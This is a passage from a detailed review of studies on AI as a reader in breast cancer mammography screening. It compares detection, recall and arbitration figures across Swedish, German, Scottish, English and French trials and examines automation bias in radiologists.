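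Lehnen and colleagues also report on an alternative to the human reader that few studies report, letting the AI flag more women. Their AI gave each mammogram a score from 1 to 10 and flagged only the 10s. In a later analysis, they added the 9s that showed a suspicious density and dropped some 10s that showed only faint calcifications. The AI's detections rose from 102 to at least 107, and arbitrations rose from 1,223 to 1,759. With a human reader instead, there were 110 detections and 1,848 arbitrations.

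The new rule would have found five of the eight cancers that the human added, with slightly fewer arbitrations and without 15,356 human readings. This result is biased in the AI's favor, because the researchers chose the rule after seeing which cancers the AI had missed. But nobody had followed up the women with a score of 9 whom both radiologists passed, so the rule might have found more than 107 cancers.

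The same question applies to the Stockholm figures. Dembrower and colleagues used 6,625 older examinations to set their AI's threshold, aiming for the AI and one radiologist to find 2% more cancers than two radiologists. The AI and one radiologist found 4% more. With a lower threshold, the AI would have flagged some of the 15 cancers that the first radiologist added, so the radiologist would have added fewer. A fair test compares a human reviewer with the best alternative use of the same money and time, which may be a more sensitive AI with more arbitration.

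#### Which cancers each reader adds

These figures give every cancer equal weight. In the German study, the AI found ten cancers that both radiologists had missed. Nine were invasive, and all nine had a biological profile typical of slow-growing tumours, which Lehnen and colleagues acknowledge may raise concerns about overdiagnosis. Four of the 13 cancers that the radiologists found and the AI missed were triple-negative, an aggressive type.

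The study included only 12 triple-negative tumours. The AI found 8 and the average radiologist 10, a difference that could easily be chance. If that pattern held generally, adding a human reader to an AI would be worth more than the count of cancers suggests.

The Stockholm results only partly support this. Of the 15 cancers found by adding the first radiologist to the AI, 13 were invasive, compared with 11 of the 19 found by adding the AI to two radiologists. When only invasive cancers are counted, the number of recalls per added cancer rises to 53 for the first radiologist and 8 for the AI, so the radiologist adds about seven times as many recalls per cancer as the AI, instead of ten times.

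The pattern disappears for invasive cancers that were larger than 2 cm or had spread to the lymph nodes. The AI alone found 78 of the 82 known cases, and two radiologists found 77. Adding a radiologist to the AI found three more of these cancers, with 232 extra recalls for each, while adding the AI to the two radiologists found five more, with 17 extra recalls for each.

### The missing follow-up

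ScreenTrustCAD counted only cancers diagnosed within three months of the mammogram. Cancers that none of the three readers flagged would not change how the strategies compare, because every strategy missed them, but cancers among the 4,286 women whom a reader flagged and the arbiters cleared could. The AI alone flagged 1,811 of these women, and radiologists alone flagged 1,985. If 1% of the women flagged only by the AI had a cancer that was already visible, the AI correctly flagged 18 cancers beyond the 19 it was credited with.

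The researchers planned to follow the women for 23 months, which ended in 2024 for the last of them. AuntMinnie's *AI successful in replacing radiologist in double-reading settings* (2024) reported that Karin Dembrower expected results on interval cancers by June 2025, but the team does not appear to have published any. In January 2026, Nicholls's *One AI, one radiologist* quoted a Viennese radiologist who still described interval cancer data as the field's next step.

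Allegretto's *AI shows promise as second reader in breast cancer screening* describes a Dutch study that suggests how much such data can matter. Researchers ran an AI on 42,236 old mammograms and paired its verdicts with those of one human reader. The original double reading had found 291 cancers. The new pair would have flagged 282 of these, as well as 29 women who later had an interval cancer and 38 whose cancer was found later still. Including the later cancers, the pair would have flagged 349 women with cancer, compared with 291 for the original double reading.

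That gain is probably overestimated, because a flag on an old mammogram does not prove that follow-up tests would have found the tumour. The pair also recalled 2,112 women instead of 1,244, because no arbiters reviewed the AI's flags.

Short follow-up tends to favour the readers who decided which women were tested. *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography* measured this effect on past examinations. The radiologists' sensitivity was 93% for cancers diagnosed within 12 months, 73% within 24 months and 54% within 36. Three AI systems matched the radiologists at 36 months but had lower sensitivity over shorter periods. The bias should be smaller in Stockholm because the hospital also acted on the AI's flags, but it remains for women whom only the AI flagged and the arbiters dismissed.

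Another Swedish trial, led by one of the ScreenTrustCAD researchers, gives some idea of how much cancer can go unseen on mammograms judged normal. Hall (2026), in *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI*, reports on 1,315 women with normal mammograms whom a different AI rated as high risk. The researchers offered some of them magnetic resonance imaging (MRI). Within 27 months, 26.1 per 1,000 women without MRI had an interval cancer or a cancer that was already large or spreading when doctors found it, compared with 4.8 per 1,000 women with MRI. This AI predicted risk, so even a perfect reader may not have been able to see many of the tumours on the mammogram.

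The Stockholm hospital replaced one of its two radiologists with the AI in June 2023, without waiting for the follow-up. The early results are less clear than the headlines suggest. AuntMinnie gives detection rates of 4.8 per 1,000 women before the change and 5.5 after, but the same table lists 93 cancers in 16,217 women before and 154 in 26,629 after, which is 5.7 and 5.8 per 1,000. Nicholls reports a 12.2% rise in detection and a 26% fall in recalls over a longer period, but again gives no figures for interval cancers.

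### Aberdeen: a human look at the AI's extra flags

The Aberdeen study, GEMINI, tested live what happens when people look again at women whom only the AI would recall. It then used the records to simulate screening without the second human reader. The readers in routine double reading could not see the AI's output, so their decisions provide a baseline that the AI did not influence.

Routine reading of 10,889 women in 2023 found 106 cancers and recalled 4.5% of the women. The AI, Mia, flagged 14.6% for recall, including 1,345 women whom the routine process had not recalled. Two or three senior readers looked at each of these cases with the AI's markings. They recalled 55 of the women, and 11 had cancer.

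That is five recalls per extra cancer, the same as for the AI in Stockholm and about the same yield as routine recalls in Aberdeen. *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection* (Ng, Oberije and colleagues, 2023) found 24 more cancers for 70 more recalls when human readers reviewed an AI's additional flags, or about three recalls per extra cancer. Across the four studies, the figure ranges from 3 to Germany's 15, well below the figure for either radiologist in the two studies that allow the comparison.

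The senior readers rejected 96% of the AI's suggestions, and most of their reviews took less than 30 seconds. De Vries and colleagues recorded that 54% of the rejections were made because earlier mammograms showed no change in the suspicious area, and another 30% because the area looked benign. The AI had not seen the earlier images, so much of what these reviewers contributed was information that the AI lacked rather than better judgement of the same image.

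A newer AI that uses earlier mammograms might take over part of that work, but the evidence so far is discouraging. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) describes a Norwegian study of 30,724 examinations in which giving an AI the earlier images made no significant difference to its overall accuracy. However, overall accuracy may not reflect an improvement limited to the doubtful cases that arbiters see.

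The 11 cancers should not all be credited to better detection by the AI. Arbiters in the routine process had already considered four of the 11 women and decided against recall, and the AI's flag led to another review. The reviewers were also senior staff instructed to recall women even for subtle changes, so a different standard may have contributed to the result. Nobody has yet reported how many of the 1,290 women the reviewers decided not to recall later developed cancer.

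### Skipping the second human when the first reader and the AI agree

In the simulation, the AI replaced the second human reader only when it and the first reader both cleared the woman, so at least one person still read every mammogram. If either flagged her, the second reader and, if necessary, an arbiter decided as before.

The rule would have cut the number of human readings by 37% and recalls by 12.2%, or about 60 women, without missing any of the 106 cancers. The first reader and the AI had passed those 60 women, but the second reader had flagged them and the hospital had recalled them. Tests found no cancer in any of them.

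A simulation is reliable here because the rule only removes flags. The hospital had recalled the women whom the rule would have spared, so the researchers knew their test results. Researchers cannot check a rule that adds flags from old records, because nobody tested the additional women, so the other half of the study had to be live.

Combining the two halves moves human effort from cases on which the first reader and the AI agree to cases that only the AI would recall. De Vries and colleagues calculate that the combination would find 10.4% more cancers than routine reading, with almost the same number of recalls. It would reduce human readings by 31% if one person reviewed each additional case the AI flagged, but by only 19% if three people did.

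#### What zero in 106 can rule out

Losing none of 106 cancers is reassuring, but the upper limit of the 95% interval is a 3.4% loss. If England's programme lost that share of the 19,291 cancers it found in 2024/25, it would miss about 660 a year at screening. To lower the limit to 1%, a study would need to find no losses among about 370 cancers, which would mean screening about 38,000 women at Aberdeen's detection rate. EDITH, a British trial of AI-assisted screening, will invite nearly 700,000 women, according to The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world's largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026). It began recruiting in December 2026.

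Results from Stockholm and Germany suggest that the true loss is above zero, at least with other AI systems. In Stockholm, the same rule would have lost the 8 cancers that only the second radiologist flagged. That is 3.2% of the 250 that two radiologists found, just inside Aberdeen's interval. In Germany, the rule would have lost four or five of 105.

The choice of threshold may explain the difference. The AI flagged 5.7% of women in Stockholm and 8.0% in Germany. The Aberdeen simulation used a more sensitive setting than the one that flagged 14.6%, so the AI passed fewer women and its passes were presumably more trustworthy. Even in Aberdeen, one variant lost a cancer. It used a stricter threshold for flagging and let the AI replace the second reader when the AI and the first reader agreed on a recall, which together saved 44% of readings.

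*Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* shows much more precisely how the loss depends on the threshold. When the AI passed the 50% of examinations with the lowest scores, it passed 0.4% of the 5,977 cancers that screening had found. At 70% it passed 1.8%, and at 90%, 7.1%. A rule that also required a human reader to pass the woman would lose fewer cancers, because the human would flag some that the AI passed.

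The Norwegian study that Yao and Chae describe proposes a more aggressive triage, which would cut human reading by about 70% and miss 2.7% of the cancers found at screening. A cut that large would leave many mammograms without any human reader, because keeping one human reader for every woman can save at most half of the reading.

#### What the simulation leaves out

In Aberdeen, a second human reader backed up the first, as in ordinary double reading. Under the new rule, often no other person would check a mammogram that the first reader had passed. First readers might become more cautious, which would reduce the savings, or they might come to rely on the AI and miss cancers that the simulation does not count. De Vries and colleagues note that their calculations also assume readers perform equally well when their workload changes.

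The savings would also be smaller across a whole service. The AI's exclusion rules prevented it from reading 1,260 mammograms, about a tenth of those it received, and those women would still need two human readers. If a tenth of all women were ineligible, the 37% saving would fall to about 33%. ScreenTrustCAD likewise excluded 2,763 women with breast implants because nobody had validated the AI for them.

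In Aberdeen, a fault in old computer code also prevented the images of 4,992 women from reaching the AI. Detection and recall rates were similar for affected and unaffected women, so the fault probably did not bias the results. But a service that no longer had second readers would have needed to find people to read those mammograms.

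## Experiments on how reviewers and arbiters treat an AI's opinion

The prospective studies sent each mammogram to arbitration only once, so they cannot show what the arbiters would have decided if they had seen different opinions. In an experiment, researchers can give arbiters the same case under two workflows, or randomize whose opinion a reviewer sees. How arbiters and reviewers respond matters because a second opinion adds nothing if arbiters dismiss the AI's flags on cancers that humans missed, or if human reviewers accept the AI's mistakes.

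### Arbitration at two London centres

Warren and colleagues built two workflows from the records of 45,602 women. The human arm used two readers' original verdicts. The AI arm kept the first reader's verdict and replaced the second reader's with one from a Google AI. Twenty-two readers, working in pairs, then settled the 8,732 cases that needed arbitration in either arm. Each pair looked at the mammogram and any earlier ones before seeing the previous opinions, which were notes and sketches from the human readers and boxes that the AI had drawn on the image.

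In the table, a woman counts as flagged before arbitration if either reader flagged her.

| | Human arm, before | Human arm, after | AI arm, before | AI arm, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 352 cancers found at the original screen | 100% | 92.6% | 99.1% | 92.3% |
| 136 interval cancers | 15.4% | 5.9% | 32.4% | 8.8% |
| 235 cancers found at the next screen | 12.8% | 5.5% | 34.0% | 8.1% |
| 44,879 women without cancer | 8.7% | 3.5% | 11.8% | 3.2% |

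Before arbitration, the AI arm had flagged 473 women with cancer, 70 more than the human arm. After arbitration, the AI arm had 356 and the human arm 347, which reduced the AI arm's lead to 9. The difference in sensitivity was then 1.2 percentage points, with an interval from −0.7 to 3.2. Replacing the second reader with AI therefore left accuracy about the same and cut total reading time by an estimated 40%, assuming an arbitration takes as long as five readings.

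Sorting the AI's flags by what later happened to the women suggests that distrust of the AI was not why the arbiters dismissed early detections. The totals for women with cancer were calculated from the published percentages.

| Women the AI flagged | Total | Arbiters overruled | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer found at the original screen | 332 | 13 | 4% |
| Cancer found later | 105 | 80 | 76% |
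| No cancer | 3,124 | 2,307 | 74% |

The arbiters almost always upheld the AI on cancers that human readers had also found at the time. Among the AI's other flags, they dismissed later cancers as often as false alarms, so they could not tell its early detections from its mistakes. The flags were still informative, since the AI flagged 28% of the women whose cancer appeared later and only 7% of those without cancer.

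Arbiters were no better at separating later cancers from false alarms when the flags came from humans. In the human arm, they removed about 59% of the flags on later cancers and about 60% of the false alarms. So the AI's lead could have disappeared even without distrust of the AI, though distrust may have contributed.

The arbiters were still worth having. They cleared 2,307 of the AI's false alarms and wrongly overruled it on 93 women with cancer, or about 25 false alarms cleared for each cancer missed. At the weight of 1/19 used earlier, clearing those false alarms is worth about 121 detections, which is more than the 93 lost.

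### Why the arbiters overruled correct flags

Some of the 93 flags were correct only by accident. A flag counted as correct if the woman had cancer, even if the AI's box was elsewhere in the breast or in the other breast. Expert radiologists had recorded the tumour's location for 84 of the 93 women, and in 36 of these the AI had not marked it. Arbiters who dismissed those boxes were right about the areas the AI had marked. Leaving out the 36 women gives at most 57 lost cancers, with about 40 false alarms cleared for each.

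The same problem makes the AI's lead before arbitration look larger than it is. On its own, the AI flagged 27% of the women with interval cancers but marked the right place in only 16%. Among women whose cancer was found at the next screen, it flagged 29% but marked the right place in only 15%.

In 24 of the 84 women, the AI had marked only the cancer. In another 20, it had marked the cancer but also drawn boxes elsewhere, and four women had more than one cancer, where the AI had found one and missed another. The 93 women had an average of 1.27 false boxes each, compared with 0.52 for all women with cancer. The software displayed no scores, so arbiters could not tell which box the AI rated most suspicious. Warren and colleagues think the false boxes may have made the correct ones less convincing.

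Earlier mammograms also seem to have influenced the arbiters. Seventy of the 93 women had one, compared with about half of all the cases in the AI arm's arbitration. The arbiters reported that the earlier image changed their decision for 46 of the 70. An area that has looked the same for three years is usually harmless, and the arbiters knew that the AI did not use the earlier images. Readers in Aberdeen often rejected the AI's suggestions for the same reason and were probably right in most cases, but the arbiters here may have missed some cancers by doing so.

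Readers also had some distrust of the AI. Of the 21 who completed a survey afterwards, 15 "somewhat trusted" it, the second-lowest of five options, and one did not trust it at all. Twelve thought it was unreliable when earlier images existed, and 12 thought it flagged too many calcifications. Only one of the 22 readers had used an AI before. Their training consisted of a ten-minute video and 100 example cases with answers, and readers in the surveys wanted more training in when to trust the AI. Arbiters were also dissatisfied with the AI's assessment in 87% of the 93 cases, compared with 48% of all the cases they settled in the AI arm, but they had overruled the AI in those 93 cases, so the higher figure adds little information.

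### Who flagged the woman in Stockholm

The London arbiters knew that their decisions would not affect any patient. Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, examined arbitration in the Stockholm study, where decisions did affect patients. They grouped 5,489 women by who had flagged them and counted how many in each group the arbiters recalled. The analysis covers slightly fewer women than the main results.

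| Who flagged the woman | Women | Recalled | Cancers found | Share of recalls with cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI only | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 | 22% |
| One radiologist only | 1,858 | 263 (14.2%) | 9 | 3.4% |
| AI and one radiologist | 632 | 244 (38.6%) | 61 | 25% |
| Two radiologists, not the AI | 629 | 360 (57.2%) | 9 | 2.5% |
| All three | 484 | 400 (82.6%) | 137 | 34% |

The arbiters were three times as likely to recall a woman flagged only by a radiologist as one flagged only by the AI. Yet recalls in the AI-only group were more than six times as likely to find cancer. Not all of the cancers in that group were trivial. AuntMinnie shows the mammogram of a 55-year-old woman whom neither radiologist had flagged. She had a 9 mm invasive tumour that had already spread to a lymph node.

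Dembrower and colleagues interpret the mismatch as a sign that radiologists rely on a colleague more than on an AI, and they warn that this may hide some of the AI's benefit. They also accept another explanation, that the AI flags signs less obvious to a radiologist.

The yields alone are not enough to decide between the two. Suppose arbiters recall every woman who they think has at least a 3% chance of cancer, whether a human or the AI flagged her. If they see nothing in most of the AI's flagged cases and a clear tumour in a few, they will recall very few of these women and find cancer in many of those they recall, even with no prejudice against the AI. Deciding between the two requires knowing how many cancers the arbiters would have found among the women they came closest to recalling. If the arbiters had recalled 14.2% of the AI-only group, 182 more women would have had tests. At a weight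 of 1/19, those tests would have been worthwhile if they had found at least 10 cancers, and only the unpublished follow-up could show whether they would have.

There is better evidence of the opposite mistake. The arbiters could see when the AI had found nothing, but they seem to have made too little use of this. They recalled 623 women whom the AI had passed, and 18 of them had cancer, which is about 34 false positive recalls for each cancer. If the arbiters recalled the most suspicious women first, the last ones they recalled had an even lower yield. A service using the weight of 1/19 would have done better to recall none of the 623. Recalling a woman is understandable when two colleagues have both called her mammogram suspicious, but most of the avoidable recalls were in those cases.

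### Choosing the first reader at random in Strasbourg

An AI's flags differ from a radiologist's in both content and source, and the London and Stockholm studies can't separate the effects of content and source. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, tried to separate them by randomising both the first reader and what the second reader knew about the first.

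The experiment used the mammograms of 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. Five radiologists and a commercial AI each gave a first reading. Four other radiologists then read all 220 cases with the first reader's boxes on the screen, and could accept or dismiss each box or add their own. There was no arbitration, so the second reader's decision was final. Whether the boxes came from the AI or from one of the five radiologists was random, as was whether the second reader was told which. The AI's boxes looked the same as the radiologists' boxes.

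| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 83.6% | 71.5% | 74.0% |
| AI, then a radiologist | 85.2% | 79.5% | 80.8% |
| One radiologist alone (average) | 84.3% | 84.5% | 84.5% |
| One radiologist, then another | 90.7% | 83.6% | 85.0% |

These figures come from the paper's results section. The abstract reports the second row as the performance of the AI alone, which makes the AI look better than it was and hides what the second reader contributed.

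The second reader's contribution depended on who had read first. When the AI read first, the second reader mainly cleared false alarms, adding 8 percentage points of specificity and less than 2 of sensitivity. When a human read first, the second reader mainly caught cancers the first had missed, adding 6 points of sensitivity and losing about 1 of specificity. Much of this difference arose because the researchers set the AI's threshold so that it would find as many cancers as the radiologists, and at that threshold it raised a great many false alarms. Sossavi and colleagues calculate that in ordinary screening, where 0.6% of women have cancer, the AI-first arrangement would recall 208 women per 1,000 and the human-first arrangement 168, compared with about 40 in real European programmes.

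Second readers corrected the AI more readily than they corrected colleagues. After adjusting for whether the first reader was right, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when the AI read first (odds ratio 2.14). Final accuracy was still lower in the AI-first group because the AI made many more errors. The AI was wrong on 26% of breasts, and second readers reduced the error rate to 19%. Human first readers were wrong on 15.5%, and second readers barely changed that rate.

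This may be because some of the AI's errors are easier to spot, not because radiologists scrutinise an AI more closely. Second readers dismissed 63% of the boxes the AI drew around large, harmless calcifications but only 21% of those around benign masses, which look more like cancer. A radiologist's false alarm presumably looked suspicious to at least one radiologist, so another is more likely to agree with it than with an AI's.

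The second readers also dismissed 13 cancers that the AI had marked, mostly small masses or subtle asymmetries, but none that a human first reader had marked. The numbers are small, and several of the 13 may involve the same tumour, because four radiologists read each case. Still, the result is consistent with the Stockholm finding that arbiters gave an AI's flag less weight than a colleague's.

Disclosure was the only part of the experiment that changed what readers knew about the source of an opinion while keeping its content the same. Second readers corrected an error in 19.1% of examinations when they knew who had read first and in 13.6% when they did not (p = 0.029). This comparison pools AI and human first readers, so the difference cannot be attributed specifically to knowing that the opinion came from an AI. Seven of the 13 dismissed cancers occurred with disclosure and six without,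 so disclosure did not appear to affect these dismissals.

### Following the AI when it is wrong

Other experiments have found the opposite problem, automation bias, in which people accept automated advice despite evidence against it. In the best-known such experiment in mammography, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (*Automation Bias in Mammography*, 2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions from what the radiologists believed was a new AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

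| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

There was no real AI, and *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) points out that the figures do not carry over directly to clinical practice. In addition, the outcome was the exact grade on the scale, and a wrong grade does not always change whether a woman is recalled.

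In a newer experiment, recording a judgement before seeing the AI's answer did little to protect radiologists from its errors. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that Filippo Pesapane's team in Milan showed six radiologists 200 mammograms and secretly shifted 30% of an AI's grades by one category. The radiologists followed the wrong grade in 36.1% of cases when they saw the AI's grade first. When they made their own judgement first, they abandoned a correct one for the AI's wrong grade in 33.9% of cases.

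The 36.1% probably overstates the AI's influence, because radiologists reading alone would sometimes have chosen the same wrong grade. The 33.9% does not have this problem. Both figures fell by about half when the radiologists used heatmaps showing which parts of the image had influenced the AI. But they used the heatmaps only in the last of three rounds with the same mammograms, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

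#### Missed cancers

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a real AI misses a cancer, which is the most important question for someone checking an AI's decisions. Ten experienced British readers read the same 60 mammograms twice, first without AI and six weeks later with it. The set included 14 cancers that the AI had missed. The median reader found 71% of these cancers (about ten) without the AI and 39% (between five and six) with it.

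Eye-tracking suggested that the readers searched less thoroughly. When the AI had missed a cancer, they fixed their gaze on 0.44 points per second instead of 0.47. This drop is small compared with the fall in sensitivity, so they may also have looked at some tumours and decided the AI was right to ignore them. Hall (2026) reports in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* that gaze changed only when the AI was wrong.

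The same readers did better with the AI on its false alarms. They correctly passed 39% of the healthy women it wrongly flagged, compared with 21% without it. The software showed a score from 10 to 100 beside each mark, and readers may have taken a low score as reassurance even though the AI had flagged the woman. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reproduces one normal mammogram on which the AI's marks scored 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers marked something to recall on it without the AI, and only two did with it.

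Both changes are toward fewer recalls, and every reader used the AI in the second round. Some of the effect could therefore come from readers becoming more reluctant to recall the second time, with or without an AI. Comparison with a group that read twice without the AI would have shown whether this happened.

Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, found that AI influenced readers in the same direction in a larger set of 758 mammograms, half from women with cancer. After seeing the AI's output, the two readers changed 168 verdicts from "flag" to "pass" and only 6 from "pass" to "flag". Of the 168 women they newly passed, 57 had cancer. After consensus discussions, the readers using the AI missed 39 cancers they had found without it and found 16 they had missed, while specificity rose from 67% to 86%.

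Whether that is a good exchange depends on how common cancer is. In the test set, the AI's influence prevented about three false positive recalls for each additional cancer missed. If sensitivity and specificity changed by the same amounts in a population where 7 women in 1,000 have cancer, it would prevent about 440 for each additional cancer missed. Almost any screening programme would accept that exchange, though none would tolerate the initial specificity of 67%.

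AI support does not always make readers miss more cancers. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (Gommers et al., 2025) tested 12 radiologists on mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had cancer. According to RSNA's *AI Spots More Lesions on Mammograms*, overall accuracy rose with the AI, and the radiologists spent more time looking at the areas that contained tumours. Average sensitivity and specificity did not clearly change, but average sensitivity can stay the same even when readers miss more of the few cancers that the AI misses.

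#### Distrust of flags, trust in passes

These results conflict less than they seem to. Arbiters in London and Stockholm and second readers in Strasbourg often rejected an AI's flag when they could see nothing suspicious themselves. Readers in Nottingham and Stockholm often gave up their own suspicion when the AI had not flagged the case. Both responses end in a pass, so they lose cancers that only the AI or only the human noticed. Catching those that only the human noticed is the reason to pay for a human check.

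The pattern isn't universal, since the Milan and Dratsch experiments used wrong advice in general, not only wrong passes. It also depends on how sparingly the AI raises flags, because people who see mostly false alarms have good reason to become sceptical. In Germany, where the safety net was triggered on only 1.5% of mammograms, radiologists accepted about half of the alerts they saw, and Eisemann and colleagues counted 204 cancers from the 541 recalls that followed. In Aberdeen, where the AI flagged a share of women about ten times as large, senior readers rejected nearly all of its additional suggestions.

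### Missing cancers because they are rare

Even without an AI, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes a laboratory experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which volunteers searched pictures for a target. They missed 7% of targets when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in 100 did.

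Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested in a working hospital whether radiologists miss more cancers when cancer is rare. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal workload of 14 radiologists, under invented names. This raised the share of cases with cancer only from about 0.3% to 1%, and no radiologist reported noticing the added cases. Later, six of the same radiologists read all 100 cases in a single session of about three hours, knowing it was a study.

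In routine work, the radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. In the session where half the cases were cancers, they missed 12% of the same ones. Of the 15 cancers missed in routine work, seven were found by all six radiologists in the session and the other eight were each found by at least one, so the tumours were visible. The false alarm rate was 27% in the session and 20% in routine work, though that difference could be chance.

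Evans and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in the comparison. The two settings differed in more than the number of cancers, and only one radiologist read each case in routine work, which makes the 30% imprecise. A false alarm in the session also had no consequences, so readers may have flagged more freely. But the change matches the laboratory results, and no hospital could raise the share of cancers among its real patients to 50% without radiologists noticing.

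Al-Bazzaz and colleagues' data show a similar shift. The original screening in Stockholm recalled 61% of the women with cancer in the study set, with a specificity of 98%. When other radiologists read the same mammograms without the AI, in a list where half the cases were cancers, they found 81%, but their specificity was only 67%. The study readers had no earlier images, which probably added to their false alarms.

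The usual explanation for the misses caused by rarity is that readers change their threshold for calling something suspicious and tend to stop searching sooner. To study tiredness, Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, followed 360 readers through the mammograms of 1,069,566 women in England. They found no fall in sensitivity over as many as 200 mammograms without a 20-minute break, although decades of laboratory work had predicted that readers would miss more as time went on. Readers became faster, from 74 seconds per case to 55, and their recall rate fell from 4.7% to 3.2%. Unlike most laboratory volunteers, they could choose when to rest, and real patients depended on them. A service therefore shouldn't assume that rest breaks will prevent the misses caused by rarity.

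### Why test sets full of cancers can mislead

Nearly all the experiments on automation bias used sets of mammograms in which a large share of the women had cancer, because a realistic set would need thousands of normal mammograms for every few dozen cancers. The high share of cancers distorts the results on reviewers' vigilance in at least two ways.

The first is that it makes readers more alert. People who find a cancer in every second or third case keep looking for the next one. They are likely to catch a larger share of an AI's misses in such a test than in routine work, where those misses are even rarer than cancer. In ScreenTrustCAD, about 1 woman in 200 had a cancer that the readers found. Among women whom the AI had passed, the figure was about 1 in 2,300. A radiologist checking only the AI's passes would encounter cancer at that second rate, which is far below the rate in any of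 these experiments.

The second distortion is that the AI is wrong much more often in test sets than in routine screening. In the Nottingham set, it missed 14 cancers and correctly passed only 6 healthy women, so trusting its passes was a bad policy. In routine screening, its passes are nearly always correct, and a reader who trusts them will rarely learn of the exceptions. Test sets therefore exaggerate how much harm automation bias does per woman screened. They may also understate how strong the bias becomes, because readers who have seen thousands of correct passes have more reason to trust the next one than readers who have just seen the AI fail.

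Even a bias that affects few women can remove much of a reviewer's value. In ScreenTrustCAD, the first radiologist added 15 cancers to the AI's total while reading blind. If seeing the AI's verdict reduced that radiologist's detection of cancers the AI missed by the same proportion as in Nottingham, the 15 would fall to about 8. The loss of about 7 cancers among 55,581 women would barely change the hospital's overall detection rate, but it would be nearly half of what the radiologist added.

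Sossavi and colleagues argue that comparisons within an experiment remain valid because both groups faced the same unusual mix of cases. This is reasonable when asking whether their second readers treated the AI differently from a colleague. The size of the difference, and even its direction, are less certain to be the same where cancers are rare. A reader who expects no cancer may dismiss an unexpected AI flag more quickly, or may rely on it as the only sign that a case deserves attention.

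Letting an AI remove the easiest mammograms from the worklist would not bring routine work much closer to the test conditions. In remarks reported by Diagnostic Imaging (2025), Wolfe said that if 0.4% of women have cancer and an AI removes half of the mammograms, the cancer rate among the rest rises only to 0.8%. Wolfe suggested testing whether readers would nonetheless behave as if cancer had become much more common.

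Evans and colleagues hid known cases in the real workload, which avoids both distortions, and they propose doing this as a routine audit. The method requires invented patient records and a way to keep them out of the official reports. In their study, radiologists found out a case was a test only when they tried to file an abnormal result, so those who missed a cancer were not told they had missed it.

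## Randomised trials and routine use with fewer human readings

Researchers can learn how radiologists behave over months of real screening, and which workflow leaves more interval cancers, by assigning each woman to one workflow and following her until the next screen. Test sets cannot show that behaviour, and a study in which every reader reads every woman's mammogram cannot compare interval cancers between workflows. MASAI, the Swedish trial that used an AI's risk score to decide how many radiologists read each mammogram, assigned and followed 105,934 women in this way. When its final results appeared in January 2026, no other randomised trial of AI-supported mammography had reported any, according to Allegretto in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*.

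### How MASAI worked

In the trial reported in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025), software randomly assigned each woman's mammogram to either ordinary double reading or AI-supported reading. In the AI-supported group, an AI system called Transpara scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10, which made up 7.2% of the total.

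The radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 or more, the software also marked suspicious areas, which the radiologists were supposed to display only after reading the image themselves. They were told to recall the 1% of women whom the AI rated most suspicious, unless its finding was an obvious false alarm. They recalled 38.9% of these women, so even with that instruction they overruled most of the AI's strongest flags.

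The same 16 radiologists read for both groups, rolling a die before each session to decide which group to read. They knew which group they had, so a radiologist with a low-scoring mammogram knew that no colleague was due to check it. Records of ordinary double reading cannot show how radiologists read under that condition, and neither could the Aberdeen simulation of skipping the second reader.

| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
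|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Consensus meetings | 2,023 | 1,958 |
| False positive recalls | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers within two years | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI-supported group needed 44% fewer readings, and screening found 29% more cancers in that group (6.4 per 1,000 women against 5.0). The reading totals are close to what we get by counting each consensus meeting as two readings. If each meeting took as long as five readings, the saving would still be about 42%.

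### How firm is the interval cancer result?

The trial mainly tested whether AI-supported reading would leave many more interval cancers. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues report the results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI-supported group and 1.76 in the other group, a ratio of 0.88 (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The protocol accepted an increase of up to 20%, and the upper limit of 1.18 is within that margin, so AI-supported reading met the criterion for non-inferiority.

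The trial's data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. They therefore do not establish the "fewer missed cancer cases" that Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced.

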